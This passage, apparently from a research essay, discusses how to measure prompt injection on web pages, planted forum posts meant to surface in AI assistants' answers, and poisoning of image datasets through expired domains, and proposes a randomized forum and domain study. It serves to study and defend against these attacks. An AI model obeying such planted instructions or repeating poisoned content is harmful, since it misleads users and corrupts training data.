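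Researchers also alter the systems they measure. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six began to publish image hashes. The supplement forums tightened their moderation, and the Python package registry stopped trusting email addresses on expired domains. If defenders tend to block the cheapest and most harmful attacks first, the attacks most likely to confirm a prediction disappear before anyone can use them. If an attack goes unused after a fix, its low cost might still have attracted attackers without the fix.

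The number of attempts is also unknown, because a crawl contains only the comments that moderators left up. The 220 injections by visitors could be nearly all that were posted or a small remainder. If moderators had deleted nine out of ten, visitors would have posted 2,200. The crawl therefore can't show whether few people tried a cheap attack or many tried it and failed, and these two cases have opposite implications for the cost estimate.

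Counting attacks also requires a decision about intent. In the combined data from Common Crawl, Censys and Shodan, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 11,722 pages. Counting only attempts to promote something or extract information gives fewer than 1,300. A site owner who tells AI systems not to reuse a biography is giving them unsolicited instructions, but few people would call that an attack. A count based on intent could also miss the fake shops and the squatter's advertisements, which affected AI systems or their training data whether or not anyone meant them to.

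### A study that could

A better test would change the cost of an attack without changing the gain. Forums could do this with the minimum account age discussed earlier. If the operators of 60 forums agreed to take part, researchers could randomly choose half of them to accept phone numbers, links and product recommendations only from accounts at least 30 days old. The questions people ask and the money to be made from false answers would stay the same.

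Forum software usually keeps posts that moderators delete or hold back, so the researchers could count failed attempts as well as successful ones. People who didn't know which rule the forum had would label suspicious posts. The researchers would ask several AI assistants the same questions every day to see which planted posts showed up in the answers.

Attackers might respond to the rule by moving to a forum without it. That would make the rule look more effective than it is, because attempts would fall in one group and rise in the other. The researchers could reduce the problem by assigning the rule by topic instead of by forum, so that the participating forums about cruise holidays, for example, either all have the rule or all lack it. They would need more forums, and some attackers would still go to sites outside the study.

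Expired domains need a different comparison because people buy them for many reasons. The number of dataset domains with new owners is informative only when compared with the number for similar domains that no dataset uses. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 of each, matched by age, price and number of incoming links, and after a year people have bought 6% of the dataset domains and 5% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 500 such studies. The researchers would then request the images both as a dataset downloader and as an ordinary browser would, to find any owners who send the two different responses.

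For both parts, the researchers should record their estimates of cost and gain before they start and leave them with a third party until the study ends. Publishing the estimates earlier could prompt someone to repair or attack the routes they describe. The researchers could do this only for weaknesses that are already public, since keeping a new one secret for a year would leave people exposed. At the end, they could rank the forums and domains twice, once by gain and past attacks alone and once with cost added, and see which ranking better matches where attacks were attempted.
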